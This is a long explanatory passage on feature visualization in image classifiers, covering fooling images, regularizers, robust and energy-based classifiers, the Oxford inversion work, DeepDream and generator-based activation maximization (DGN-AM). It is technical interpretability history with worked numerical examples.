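The images contained features of their target classes. The one for "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the one for "starfish" combined the blue of water with the orange of the animal. Many images repeated one element, and removing some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. Nguyen and colleagues took this as a sign that networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features more than the overall structure of objects. A fooling image can therefore show some of the features a network uses, although a viewer may recognize them only after learning the class.

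The images depended partly on the network they were evolved on. Two copies of AlexNet, trained from different random initial weights, agreed on the top label for 64.4 percent of the images evolved on one of them. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which has a different architecture, agreed on about 20 percent. Agreement would be 0.1 percent if the second network chose labels at random.

One remedy is to train the network on fooling images as an additional class. This failed for LeNet. Even after the procedure was repeated until there were 15 networks, evolution still found images with a median confidence of 99.15 percent. For AlexNet, retraining lowered the median from 88.1 to 11.7 percent, but the retrained network also assigned the new class to 45 of 70 recognizable pictures from Picbreeder. It had learned to detect the style of the indirect encoding, which might not help against other kinds of fooling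 images.

### Why the search ends in such images

Nguyen and colleagues' main explanation for fooling images is that a classifier learns the probability of a label given an image, P(y|x), rather than the probability of the image, p(x). Training only requires it to separate the classes on photographs. Almost all possible images are unlike any photograph, but the classifier still divides them among its 1,000 classes, and it can assign very high confidence to those far from any class boundary. A search that maximizes only confidence isn't constrained to stay near photographs.

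The number of pixels makes this worse. Suppose a score is roughly linear in the image, with a slope of 0.01 or −0.01 for each of a colour image's 150,528 values. Changing every value by 0.0065 in the favourable direction raises the score by about 9.8, while changes of the same size with random signs typically move it by about 0.025. The gradient gives the favourable signs, so a search can raise the score greatly by changing each value negligibly, whereas random noise almost never does.

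Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, offer a tentative reason why fine detail dominates. In networks similar to AlexNet, the five first-layer filters for the coarsest edges had an average activation of 90 on photographs, while the five for the finest edges had 5.4. For a second-layer unit to respond equally to both, its weights on the fine filters would have to be about 17 times as large. The gradient passes back through the same weights, so it would change fine detail much more than coarse detail. The researchers had not yet tested whether the weights follow this pattern.

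Features repeat in these images because an extra copy, such as a second pair of fox ears, raises the class score a little further, and without a prior, no term in the energy penalizes it.

### Four regularizers

Yosinski and colleagues accepted that the search needs a prior and tried four simple ones. Instead of adding a penalty to the energy, they alternated each gradient step with an operation r that makes the image slightly more regular:

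x ← r(x + η ∂s/∂x),

where η is the step size. This is more general than a penalty, because some operations do not correspond to the gradient of any R(x).

**Decay** multiplies the whole image by 1 − θ, where θ is small. It has the same effect as the Oxford penalty on squared length and prevents a few extreme pixels from dominating the image.

**Blur** replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. With a Gaussian blur of width 1 pixel, stripes that alternate from one pixel to the next keep only about 1 percent of their contrast, while stripes that repeat every 20 pixels keep 95 percent. Repeated blurs add up (four of width 0.5 equal one of width 1), so the program can save time by blurring only every few steps. Mahendran and Vedaldi's total-variation penalty has a similar effect.

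**Clipping pixels with small norm** removes faint patterns from the background. The search fills the whole image with these patterns because nearly every pixel has some influence on the activation. The program computes each pixel's norm, the length of its vector of red, green and blue values, and sets a chosen percentage of pixels with the smallest norms to zero, which represents the average photograph's colour at that position.

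**Clipping pixels with small contribution** ranks pixels by how much they matter to the unit. To estimate how much the activation would change if a pixel were set to zero, the program multiplies each of the pixel's three colour values by its gradient, adds the products and takes the absolute value. A single backward pass gives this estimate for every pixel, whereas setting each pixel to zero in turn and measuring the change would take 51,529 forward passes for an image of 227 by 227 pixels.

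Decay and blur assume that images in general have moderate pixel values and similar neighbouring pixels. Clipping by contribution removes pixels that have little effect on the unit's activation. It identifies them using the unit's own gradient, so it does not correspond to any fixed prior p(x).

The researchers drew 300 random combinations of settings, looked at the results and kept four.

| Setting | Decay per step | Blur width, every 4 steps | Pixels clipped by norm | Pixels clipped by contribution |
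|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 0.5 | 50% | none |
| B | 0.3 | no blur | 20% | none |
| C | 0.0001 | 1.0 | none | none |
| D | none | 0.5 | none | 90% |

Setting A shows a few important regions on an empty background, B shows fine detail, and C shows broad shapes. Yosinski and colleagues considered C the best single setting and used it for most of their pictures. C uses no clipping, and its decay removes only about 1 percent of the contrast in 100 steps, so most of the regularization probably came from the blur.

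The researchers judged that one can guess the class from a set of these images in nearly every case. But they had chosen both the settings and many of the published images for being interpretable, so part of the prior was their own judgement of what looked interpretable.

Their pictures of hidden units provided evidence missing from the top photographs. One fifth-layer channel responded most strongly to dog faces, and its top nine photographs contained no flowers. But its synthesized images partly showed flowers, and the channel did respond to flowers on a blanket in front of a webcam. Another channel responded to the faces of people, cats and lions, although ImageNet has no class for faces. Yosinski and colleagues took such channels as a sign that some layers represent things locally. This is in tension with the doubts of Szegedy and colleagues but does not refute them, because the channels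 were not compared with random directions.

They also concluded that classifiers contain some knowledge of whole objects, which the fooling images had cast doubt on. Some of their beetles had a coherent structure more than 100 pixels across, which a blur of one pixel cannot supply. This went against the common assumption that a network trained to tell classes apart learns a jaguar's spots and ignores its four legs. They suggested that earlier priors may have been too weak to bring out the network's knowledge of whole objects.

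### Training the classifier against small changes

Another remedy leaves the search bare and changes the network. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, object to regularizers because it becomes hard to separate the effect of the model from that of the added prior. They used adversarial training instead, which chooses the network's weights to minimize

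the average over training images of max loss(x + δ, y), with |δ| ≤ ε.

For every training image, the program takes seven gradient steps to find a change δ that raises the loss as much as possible, then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the changed image correctly. The limit ε on the length of δ was 3. The ostrich changes had a length of about 2.5, assuming colour images of 224 by 224 pixels.

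Suppose a coarse pattern and a fine pattern both distinguish cats from dogs. The classes differ by a length of 20 in the coarse pattern and 0.2 in the fine one. A change of length 3 is 15 times the fine difference, more than enough to erase it, but only 15% of the coarse difference. A network that relied on the fine pattern would fail under attack, so such training favours the coarse pattern, which people can also see.

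Engstrom and colleagues then maximized the activation of single units in the layer before the output, starting from photographs or noise. They took 200 steps of length 1 and used no regularizer. For an ordinary ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, the results mostly looked meaningless and often resembled the starting image. For the adversarially trained version, maximizing a given unit produced the same recognizable pattern, such as stripes or red limbs, from different starting images. The pattern also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most strongly, which is good evidence that it was not an artifact of the search.

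The robust network classified only 57.90 percent of unaltered ImageNet test photographs correctly, compared with 76.13 percent for the ordinary network. When an attacker could add a perturbation of length up to 3 to each photograph, the robust network classified 35.16 percent correctly and the ordinary one 0.13 percent.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used the same kind of network to generate images of a class. They drew a blurry starting image from a Gaussian fitted to the class's photographs, then searched nearby for an image with a high class score. Their ImageNet images beat those of BigGAN, then a leading image generator, by 259 to 233 on the Inception Score, which rates images using another classifier. They did much worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, with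 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4, where lower is better.

Santurkar and colleagues explain the discrepancy by noting that their images are in effect adversarial examples, which tend to carry over to other classifiers and so are likely to score high on any measure based on classifier confidence. The starting images also contribute the typical colours and layout of the class, so not everything in the final picture comes from the class unit. It is still striking that the classifier behind the ImageNet pictures was only 45 percent accurate.

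### Classifiers trained as energy-based models

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, gave the network a prior of its own. They defined the energy of an image from the scores of all classes,

E(x) = −ln Σⱼ exp(sⱼ(x)),

and the probability p(x) as proportional to exp(−E(x)). Any classifier defines such an energy, but ordinary training leaves it unconstrained. If a network added 5 to every class score whenever the input was static, its class probabilities would not change at all, yet static would become 148 times as probable under p(x).

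This also throws light on the Oxford group's choice. The formula for ln Pᵢ gives

sᵢ(x) = ln Pᵢ(x) − E(x) = ln Pᵢ(x) + ln p(x) + constant.

Maximizing the raw score is therefore the same as maximizing the log-probability of the class plus the log of a prior contained in the network. In an ordinary classifier that prior is untrained, so it does not protect against fooling images.

Grathwohl and colleagues trained a network that learns the labels and also learns to lower the energy of real photographs and raise the energy of images it currently makes too probable. To find these images, the program takes 20 steps of Langevin sampling, following the energy's gradient downhill and adding some random noise at each step. It usually starts from a stored earlier sample, but sometimes from noise.

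They trained their networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs. To compare classifiers, they started from noise and searched for images that each one classified as a car with more than 90 percent confidence. For the ordinary classifier, the search produced unstructured noise. For an adversarially trained one, it produced images with some structure but no realism, and for the energy-based classifier, it produced images showing parts of cars. The energy-based classifier's accuracy was 92.9 percent, compared with 93.6 percent for the same architecture with ordinary training.

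Training runs regularly diverged, and the researchers had to restart them with different settings. Each sampling step also takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training, which limited the method to small problems.

### What these networks can tell us about ordinary ones

Both kinds of training build the prior into the weights instead of adding it to the search. The picture then shows more faithfully what the unit responds to, but the unit belongs to a different network. A researcher who wants to understand an existing classifier cannot study a retrained one instead, because a unit in the new network may have no counterpart in the old one.

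The unreadable pictures from ordinary networks may accurately show what their units encode. The robust ResNet-50 lost 18 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered photographs, perhaps because it no longer used fine patterns that help to tell classes apart. Engstrom and colleagues interpret adversarial examples as a sign that ordinary networks rely on features that people do not use or even recognize. If so, a clear picture from a robust network shows what a classifier can learn when training rules out such features, and a regularizer that removes them from the picture of an ordinary unit hides part of what the unit encodes.

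Later work has mostly used robust classifiers to make images. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) uses one to steer a diffusion model towards a chosen class as the model turns noise into an image step by step. *MAGIC* (2022) trains a "quasi-robust" classifier against smaller changes to the input, and this classifier keeps a high accuracy while still allowing image synthesis. Training against smaller changes might also bring a classifier's features closer to those of an ordinary network, but high accuracy alone does not show that the two use the same features.

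## One energy function for three kinds of image: the Oxford work of 2014 to 2016

To study an ordinary classifier, a researcher has to keep its weights fixed and put the prior into the search. Andrea Vedaldi, who had worked on the class images, did this at Oxford with Aravindh Mahendran. In 2014 they asked how much of a photograph they could recover from the activations it produces in one layer. They then extended the method to activation maximization and to a third kind of image, an exaggerated photograph, and described all three as regularized energy minimization. They published this version in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in May 2016.

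### Three losses

Let Φ(x) be the list of all activations that an image x produces in a layer, and let Φ₀ be a target list of the same length. The energy in the 2016 paper is

E(x) = R_α(x) + R_TV(x) + C ℓ(Φ(x), Φ₀).

R_α penalizes extreme pixel values and R_TV penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels. Together they act as the prior. The loss ℓ is low when the activations are what the researcher wants. The constant C corresponds to 1/λ in the earlier energy, so a large C means a weak prior. Switching from one kind of image to another requires changing only the loss and its target.

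For inversion, Φ₀ holds the activations of a photograph x₀, and the loss is

ℓ = |Φ(x) − Φ₀|² / |Φ₀|².

The search starts from random noise, so the activations are its only source of information about that particular photograph.

For activation maximization, the loss is

ℓ = −(Φ(x)·Φ₀) / Z,

where Φ₀ is 1 for the chosen unit and 0 for all the others. The product is then simply s(x), which gives the familiar energy. Activations differ greatly in size between networks, so Z scales s(x) by the unit's highest activation on ImageNet's validation photographs and by the area of the image region that can affect the unit.

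Exaggeration, which Mahendran and Vedaldi call caricaturization, uses the same product. Φ₀ holds a photograph's activations, with negative values set to zero, and Z is |Φ₀|². The search starts from the photograph and strengthens whatever the layer already responds to in it.

Suppose a layer has three units and a photograph produces the activations (2, 0, 1). The inversion loss is 0 for any image with the same activations. An image with doubled activations, (4, 0, 2), has an inversion loss of 1, the same as an image that produces no activation. The exaggeration loss is −1 for the photograph and −2 for the image with doubled activations, so the search moves towards the latter. Activation maximization for the third unit would rank an image with activations (0, 0, 9) above both.

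Multiplying out the square shows how inversion and exaggeration are related:

|Φ(x) − Φ₀|² / |Φ₀|² = 1 − 2 Φ(x)·Φ₀ / |Φ₀|² + |Φ(x)|² / |Φ₀|².

If none of the photograph's activations are negative, the middle term is twice the exaggeration loss. The last term grows with the activations and stops the search from overshooting the target.

### Pixel range and total variation

The range penalty R_α is based on the length of each pixel's vector of red, green and blue values, measured from the average colour. The program divides this length by a typical value, B = 80, raises the result to the power α = 6 and averages over all pixels. A vector of typical length contributes 1, one half as long contributes 1/64, and one twice as long contributes 64, so the penalty hardly affects ordinary pixels. The researchers also set a hard limit of 160 on the length, but this was not enough on its own because many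 pixels ended up at the limit.

Contrast needs a penalty for different reasons in different networks. Some networks have normalization layers that cancel out changes in overall contrast, so the activations don't determine it. In networks without these layers, contrast can grow without limit, which Erhan and colleagues prevented by fixing the image's length.

To compute the total variation R_TV, the program finds the differences between each pixel and its neighbours to the right and below. It adds the squares of the two differences and raises the sum to the power β/2. It then adds up the results over the whole image and all three colours, and multiplies the total by a constant. Standard total variation has β = 1, which for a single row of pixels gives the sum of the absolute differences. Setting β = 2 gives the sum of the squared differences.

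| Row of pixels | Absolute differences (β = 1) | Squared differences (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

Both versions penalize the stripes most. With absolute differences, a sharp edge and an even ramp receive the same penalty. With squared differences, the ramp's penalty is a quarter of the edge's, so this version favours blur.

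Mahendran and Vedaldi nevertheless chose β = 2, because β = 1 left isolated spikes all over the inverted images. Convolutional networks sample the image at intervals, and the activations mainly constrain the pixels at the sampled positions. If one such pixel has to be 1 and the brightness falls evenly to 0 over a radius r, the slope is 1/r over an area of πr². The penalty for β = 1 is then πr, so the narrowest spike has the smallest penalty. For β = 2 the penalty is π for any radius, so a narrow spike has no advantage.

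Exponents below 1 better match the differences between neighbouring pixels in real photographs, but they make the spikes worse. The Oxford researchers therefore accepted a less accurate description of photographs to get cleaner pictures. The softness of the pictures comes from this choice, not from the network. A gradient step on the squared differences moves each pixel towards the average of its neighbours, so it acts much like the blurring that Yosinski and colleagues used.

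### The descent and its constants

The search is a form of gradient descent with a separate step size for every pixel value. If g is the gradient of the energy with respect to that value, each step computes

G ← 0.9 G + g²

μ ← 0.9 μ − g / (1/η₀ + √G)

x ← x + μ.

G is a running total of recent squared gradients, so a pixel value whose gradient has been large takes smaller steps relative to that gradient. The velocity μ smooths the path by carrying over most of the previous step. The program then clips each value to the range from −160 to 160.

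The researchers derived the initial step size η₀ from the range penalty R_α. They calculated that a step size of B²/α would bring a pixel of typical intensity to zero in one step if R_α were the only term, and they used a hundredth of this, about 10.7. The search runs for 300 steps, which take a few seconds for shallow layers and a few minutes for deep ones on an ordinary processor.

They scaled the loss and both penalties so that each is around 1 for a reasonable image. This let them fix every constant except C, instead of retuning the constants for every representation. They used C = 1 for activation maximization in convolutional networks. For inverting AlexNet, they used C = 300 up to the third convolutional layer and reduced it in stages to 1 for the deepest layers.

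### DeepDream

Google engineers made this kind of image famous in June 2015. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) described a program that runs any photograph through a classifier up to a chosen layer, then changes the photograph to enhance whatever that layer detected. If a cloud looks slightly like a bird, the program makes it look more like one. This strengthens the response to birds in the next round, and the process repeats until a detailed bird appears in the sky. The engineers released the code two weeks later with the post *DeepDream* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015).

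The code in the notebook *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)* maximizes the length of the vector of all the layer's activations, |Φ(x)|. It does this by maximizing half the squared length, ½|Φ(x)|², whose derivative with respect to each activation is the activation itself. The program therefore copies the activations into the layer's gradient and backpropagates to the pixels.

The Oxford exaggeration loss instead uses the activations of the original photograph throughout. In the example with activations (2, 0, 1), both methods first push the first unit twice as hard as the third. If the activations then change to (6, 0, 1), the Oxford method keeps that ratio, but DeepDream pushes the first unit six times as hard as the third, so its objective favours the responses that grow fastest.

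The notebook does not penalize unnatural images, but it works at several scales, which its code calls octaves. It shrinks the photograph three times, each time by a factor of 1.4, and starts with the smallest copy, which measures about 373 by 210 pixels for a photograph of 1024 by 575. After ten gradient steps, the program subtracts the shrunken photograph from the result, enlarges the remaining detail, adds it to the next larger copy and continues from there. A unit receives input from a region with a fixed size in pixels, and that region covers more of the scene on a small copy. The first scale therefore produces large structures, and later ones add finer detail. Each step changes the pixel values by 1.5 brightness levels on average, whatever the size of the gradient.

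The results depended strongly on the network. One trained mostly on images of animals filled clouds with animals. The starting photograph also influenced which objects appeared and where. In landscapes, towers and pagodas lined the horizon. The photograph's influence fades if the program repeatedly zooms in slightly on its output and processes it again. According to the notebook, some patterns then keep coming back, and random noise works equally well as a starting image.

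Mordvintsev and colleagues also produced class images, using a prior that favours correlation between neighbouring pixels. Their images for "dumbbell" all included a muscular arm, and they suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without one. This prior contains no information about arms, so the arm must have come from what the network learned. A photograph of a weightlifter would not have shown this fault clearly, because it would include an arm whether or not the network associated arms with dumbbells.

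DeepDream mixes the responses of an entire layer, so its pictures do not show what any particular unit encodes. Google researchers later applied the same techniques to single units, as Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) describe in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*.

The Oxford versions of exaggerated images change with layer depth in a similar way. One example uses a photograph of a red fox and VGG-M, a network similar to AlexNet with more and smaller filters. The first block of layers only made the colours more intense. The second convolutional layer brought out long, straight structures, the fourth brought out round structures, and the fifth brought out the fox's head. The fully connected layers near the output, whose units each receive input from the whole image, added more fox heads to the background.

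### Jitter and the tree frog

DeepDream also shifts the image by a random amount before each gradient step and shifts it back afterwards. The Google notebook uses shifts of up to 32 pixels in each direction. Mahendran and Vedaldi adopted this jitter and wrote it as part of the energy, replacing the loss for one position with its average over all shifts of 0 to T − 1 pixels horizontally and vertically. The program draws one random shift for each step instead of computing this average.

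They set T to about a quarter of the layer's stride, the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions at which the layer samples the image. For AlexNet's class units the stride is 32 and T is 8, which gives 64 possible shifts. Suppose a fine pattern raises the activation by 8, but lines up with the sampling grid at only one of the 64 shifts, so it contributes 0.125 on average. A coarse shape that raises the activation by 2 at every shift contributes 2, so the search produces the coarse shape.

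To test jitter, the Oxford researchers maximized AlexNet's "tree frog" unit with and without it. The image made with jitter contained larger and crisper structures. They compared images for only this unit and reported no measurement of the effect.

Unlike the two penalties, which depend only on the image, jitter changes what the search maximizes, from the unit's activation at one position to its average activation over slightly shifted copies of the image. If a unit does respond to a fine pattern at one exact position, jitter removes that pattern from the picture.

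### Inverting hand-designed descriptions

Mahendran and Vedaldi first tested inversion on HOG (histogram of oriented gradients), a hand-designed description of images from before learned networks became dominant. HOG records how strongly the brightness changes in each of 18 directions within small square cells, then normalizes the results over blocks of cells. They built a convolutional network that computes HOG exactly, so that they could get its gradient by backpropagation. They did the same for a dense version of SIFT, a related description with eight directions.

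Mahendran and Vedaldi compared their method with HOGgle, a program by Vondrick and colleagues trained to turn HOG descriptions back into images. Averaged over 100 ImageNet photographs, the inversion loss was 36.6 percent for the Oxford method and 60.1 percent for HOGgle. HOGgle took 2 to 3 seconds per image, compared with 60 for the Oxford method. Vondrick and colleagues had tried direct optimization and found it no better than HOGgle. Mahendran and Vedaldi attribute their success with it to their choice of regularizer and to having an exact gradient.

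Standard HOG assigns each brightness change to a single direction. When the Oxford researchers split each change between the two nearest directions, as SIFT does, the error fell to 11.6 percent, close to SIFT's 9.4 percent. The images recovered from SIFT were still much more detailed, which Mahendran and Vedaldi attribute to HOG's heavier normalization.

The error therefore measures how closely the search matched the target activations, not how much information the description retains. A layer that produced the same activations for every image would give an error of zero and retain nothing. The researchers chose to measure the error in activations because they wanted to find images that differ from the original but produce the same activations. To judge what information survives, one has to see what the recovered images have in common with the photograph.

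### Inverting AlexNet

AlexNet was not much harder to invert than HOG, even though it is much larger and deeper. With a suitably weak prior, the inversion loss stayed between 10 and 20 percent in every layer.

The 2014 paper gives detailed figures for three weights on the total-variation penalty. It reports error as the distance between the recovered and target activations, as a percentage of the average distance between the activations of two test photographs. This scale differs from the 2016 one, and HOG itself had an error of 28.1 percent on it.

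| AlexNet layer | Weight 0.5 | Weight 5 | Weight 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 10.0% | 20.2% | 40.8% |
| Third convolutional | 14.5% | 14.4% | 25.6% |
| Fifth convolutional | 12.6% | 15.4% | 25.7% |
| First fully connected | 12.4% | 14.2% | 18.6% |
| Class scores | 5.3% | 5.9% | 8.5% |

A strong penalty quadruples the error in the first layer, where the activations depend on fine detail that the penalty blurs. In the last layer, it raises the error by only about three percentage points. The researchers used the strongest setting for that layer because it produced the most readable pictures.

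The network gave the recovered image the same label as the original in more than 80 percent of cases for most layers, provided C was suitable. For each of 24 photographs, searches from 24 random starts ended with almost the same error, except in the deepest layers at C = 1. Differences between the resulting images therefore mostly reflect changes that have little effect on the activations, rather than failed searches.

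The third check was a study of thirteen people unfamiliar with this line of research. They saw pairs of images recovered from the same layer with different strengths of prior, and chose the one whose content was easier to understand. Some regularization was always better than none, and for the deepest layers people favoured strong regularization. The participants judged only how easy the images were to understand, so the result does not show that the preferred images were more faithful to the layer.

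### What the layers retain

The images recovered from AlexNet's first few layers were nearly exact copies of the photograph. Those from later layers, up to the last convolutional layer, were increasingly blurred but still showed the details of the particular animal or object. Images recovered from the fully connected layers had parts arranged in a similar but not identical way to those in the photograph. Even the 1,000 class scores retained some details of the individual image, although the image consists of 154,587 numbers and the scores are supposed to indicate only its class.

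Mahendran and Vedaldi published images for the VGG networks but no error values. Images from VGG-M were sharper than those from AlexNet. VGG-16, which has many more layers with very small filters, lost detail more gradually and preserved a fox's nose and eyes better in its last convolutional layers.

Inverting the representation of the same image several times reveals more than inverting it once. For a photograph of a spoonbill, a wading bird, inversions from a late convolutional layer of VGG-16 showed the legs in different positions. Inversions from a fully connected layer showed several copies of the bird or its parts at different places and sizes. For an abstract painting, the texture stayed the same while the corners, edges and coloured patches moved. A single inversion would have shown only one of these arrangements, which could have been mistaken for the one encoded in the layer.

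The prior is too simple to produce a fox's face, so the face is good evidence that the activations contain information about it. The smooth areas around the face are weaker evidence, because deep layers leave much of the image undetermined and the prior fills in the rest. With a much weaker prior, the search still matched the activations of these layers very accurately, but the images hardly looked like photographs. Some inversions also had large green areas, which Mahendran and Vedaldi think come from the network, since the prior treats all three colours alike.

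Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, instead trained a second network to turn activations into images. It recovered colours and rough outlines even from a classifier's final class probabilities. Once trained, such a network can be much faster than a search, but it can also supply typical content that it learned from photographs. Mahendran and Vedaldi add that it may produce an average of all the images that fit the activations, which would hide the variety that repeated searches reveal.

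The Oxford researchers also inverted parts of a layer, leaving the other activations out of the loss. AlexNet's early layers consist of two halves that do not exchange information. Inverting one half recovered mainly colours, and inverting the other recovered mainly sharp edges and brightness, although nothing in the training required this division. When the researchers kept only a central window of 5 by 5 positions, the recovered content in some layers covered a clearly smaller area than the region that can affect those units.

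### Why inversion does not explain a single unit

A good inversion shows what a whole layer retains about a photograph, but it does not show how the individual units divide up that information. Suppose two units have activations a and b, and someone replaces them with two mixtures, (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. For any two images, the squared distance between their pairs of activations stays the same:

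½(Δa + Δb)² + ½(Δa − Δb)² = Δa² + Δb²,

where Δ stands for the difference between the images. The inversion loss is therefore the same for every image, and the search has the same best images as before. If the first unit responded to fur and the second to stripes, each new unit now responds to a combination of the two, and inversion cannot detect the change. The same is true of any rotation of the layer's activations, including one that turns every unit into a random mixture.

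DeepDream's objective is also unchanged, because a rotation preserves the length of the activation vector. Activation maximization changes, because the gradient of (a + b)/√2 points towards fur with stripes, while the gradient of a points only towards fur. Of these methods, only activation maximization can therefore help settle whether single units are more meaningful than the random directions that Szegedy and colleagues tested.

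An object detector built on HOG multiplies an image's HOG description by a template of weights, some of them negative. HOG values are never negative, so no image has the template as its description, and the template cannot be inverted directly. Vondrick and colleagues set the negative weights to zero and inverted the result. Mahendran and Vedaldi instead maximized the detector's score, which uses the negative weights too, and obtained finer details such as the spokes of a bicycle wheel.

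Mahendran and Vedaldi then maximized single units throughout VGG-M and VGG-16. For each convolutional layer they showed the first few filters in the network's own order, to avoid hand-picking ones that were easy to interpret, as they noted Yosinski and colleagues had done. The first layer produced coloured edges and blobs. Deeper layers produced much more complex patterns. Some suggested objects or parts of objects, but most had no obvious meaning. They suggested that meaning may only emerge from several activations together.

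This small sample of units is more representative than a selection of the clearest pictures, but its results have two possible explanations. The units may lack a simple meaning, or the prior may have been too weak to make a meaningful pattern recognizable. The class units give some support to the second explanation, because their intended meaning is known and the search still scrambled the parts, as in the class images of 2013. Researchers in Wyoming and Freiburg soon replaced the smoothness penalties with a prior learned from photographs.

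## Image generators as the prior: DGN-AM and Plug and Play Generative Networks

A smoothness penalty constrains neighbouring pixels but has no information about where a dog's legs go. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) uses a prior that a network learned from photographs. The method, deep generator network activation maximization (DGN-AM), adjusts a code of 4,096 numbers instead of adjusting pixels directly, and a generator turns the code into an image.

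### Training the generator

Dosovitskiy and Brox had already trained the generator and released it. It reverses the first six layers of CaffeNet, a minor variant of AlexNet. The sixth layer, fc6, is the first fully connected one and has 4,096 units. Let F stand for these six layers, so that a photograph x has the code z = F(x). The generator G receives z and has to reproduce x. During training, F stayed fixed while the weights of G changed to minimize the sum of three losses:

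|G(z) − x|² + |C(G(z)) − C(x)|² − ln D(G(z)).

The pixel loss, |G(z) − x|², compares the reproduction with the photograph directly. The feature loss compares the activations that C computes for the two images at the end of CaffeNet's convolutional layers. The adversarial loss uses another network, the discriminator D, which estimates the probability that an image is a real photograph. D learns to distinguish photographs from reproductions, while the generator learns to make reproductions that D classifies as photographs. Researchers call such a pair a generative adversarial network, or GAN.

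With the pixel loss alone, each image would be a blurry average of the photographs that have nearly the same code. D can easily recognize a blurry reproduction, so the adversarial loss discourages blur. Nguyen and colleagues later trained a generator without the adversarial loss, and its images were blurrier. With the adversarial loss alone, the generator could produce the same few convincing images whatever the code. The pixel and feature losses tie each code to its own photograph.

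### Searching over codes

For a chosen unit, the energy is now a function of the code:

E(z) = −s(G(z)) + λR(z),

where R penalizes long codes. The weights of the generator and of the network under study stay fixed. One step of the search is

z ← (1 − λ)z + ε ∂s(G(z))/∂z.

The 2016 DGN-AM formula penalizes the length of the code, with λ = 0.005. The decay in this update, which comes from the follow-up paper, corresponds to a penalty of half the squared length.

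To compute the gradient, backpropagation runs from the unit down to the pixels and then on through the generator to the code. The derivative for one code number zⱼ is

Σₖ (∂s/∂xₖ)(∂xₖ/∂zⱼ),

where k runs over all pixel values. One code number affects many pixels at once, and the search changes it only as far as its effects on them add up to a higher activation. Fine static that excites the unit cannot build up unless the generator can draw it.

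A generator is a stricter prior than a penalty. A penalty raises the energy of unnatural images, but a high enough activation can outweigh it, whereas the search can never reach an image that the generator cannot produce. A color image of 227 by 227 pixels contains 154,587 numbers, and a code of 4,096 numbers can reach only a thin surface within the space of such images.

Suppose a generator turns a one-number code z into a two-pixel image G(z) = (z, z), so the pixels are always equal. A unit with weights (3, 4) has activation 7z. With the penalty z²/2, the best code is 7 and the preferred image is (7, 7). A unit with weights (4, 3) gets the same image. A unit with weights (1, −1) has activation 0 for every code, and the search returns a uniform grey image. In all three cases the generator makes the pixels equal, but you can't tell this from the images alone.

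The researchers also limited each number in the code to between zero and three standard deviations, computed from validation photographs. This crude prior on the codes improved the images substantially. They chose the penalty weight, the learning rate and the number of steps by trying random settings and keeping those that produced the best-looking images. Human judgement therefore influenced the prior, as it had with the four regularizers of Yosinski and colleagues. The researchers found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognizable its image was.

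Nguyen and colleagues compared generators that invert four different layers. Codes from the third and fifth convolutional layers produced repeated fragments, while codes from fully connected layers produced whole objects, with the best images coming from fc6. They suggest that the fragments appear because each number in a convolutional code describes only a small region, whereas a number in a fully connected code can affect the entire image. A search over convolutional codes has to adjust the regions separately, so nothing determines whether the picture contains one robin or four. Convolutional codes also have far more numbers, which may make them harder to search.

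### Where the content comes from

DGN-AM produced single, centred objects with natural colours, such as a table lamp with its shade and base. The DGN-AM paper presents this as further evidence that classifiers learn the structure of whole objects. But the generator was trained on the same photographs and had also learned this structure.

Background objects pose the same problem. Nguyen and colleagues argue that if the synthesized image for "lawn mower" contains grass, one can be more confident that the unit has learned to respond to grass. This argument was stronger for the arms in Mordvintsev and colleagues' dumbbell pictures, because that prior contained nothing about arms. ImageNet contains pictures of lawn mowers in their usual surroundings, so a generator trained on it may add grass to any lawn mower.

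To test how much the generator contributes, the researchers trained three new networks with CaffeNet's architecture. Each had 2,000 classes, 1,000 with ordinary ImageNet photographs and 1,000 with altered versions of them. They shuffled the quarters of each photograph for one network, swapped the colour channels for another and blurred the photographs for the third. They then ran DGN-AM on all three networks with the original generator. Units for the ordinary classes often gave whole, sharp objects in natural colours. Units for the altered classes gave cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail, depending on the network.

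The generator therefore does not force every image to look natural, which may be because of how it was trained. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* points out that an ordinary GAN only learns to fool its discriminator from random codes, whereas this generator also learned to invert real activations. Codes unlike any in its training can produce patterns that resemble no particular object. However, colour, sharpness and layout are broad properties, and the researchers knew in advance what they should be. The test does not show whether the grass under a lawn mower comes from the unit.

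In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe a practical use for the colour result. If a programming error swaps the colour channels of every image before the images reach the network, the network trains on the swapped images and may classify them well. The error may therefore not show in the network's accuracy, but it would show in its preferred images.

Another experiment explained why some class units gave poor pictures, such as patches of fur instead of a dog on four legs. Nguyen and colleagues picked five such classes and moved the photographs showing a standard view of the object into new classes. After retraining, the unit for standard school buses produced an entire bus with wheels and windows, and the unit for standard Irish terriers produced a standing dog. The units for the remaining photographs still produced non-standard views. In the original data, only 2 percent of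 school bus photographs and 4 percent of Irish terrier photographs showed a standard view, compared with 31 percent for table lamps and 49 percent for bramblings, a kind of finch. Since the generator stayed the same, the difference must have come from what the units had learned.

### Other networks

The generator also worked for an AlexNet trained on 2.5 million photographs of 205 kinds of places. Its images for a network that recognizes human actions in video were less sharp. That network differed from CaffeNet in both architecture and training data, so either could be the reason.

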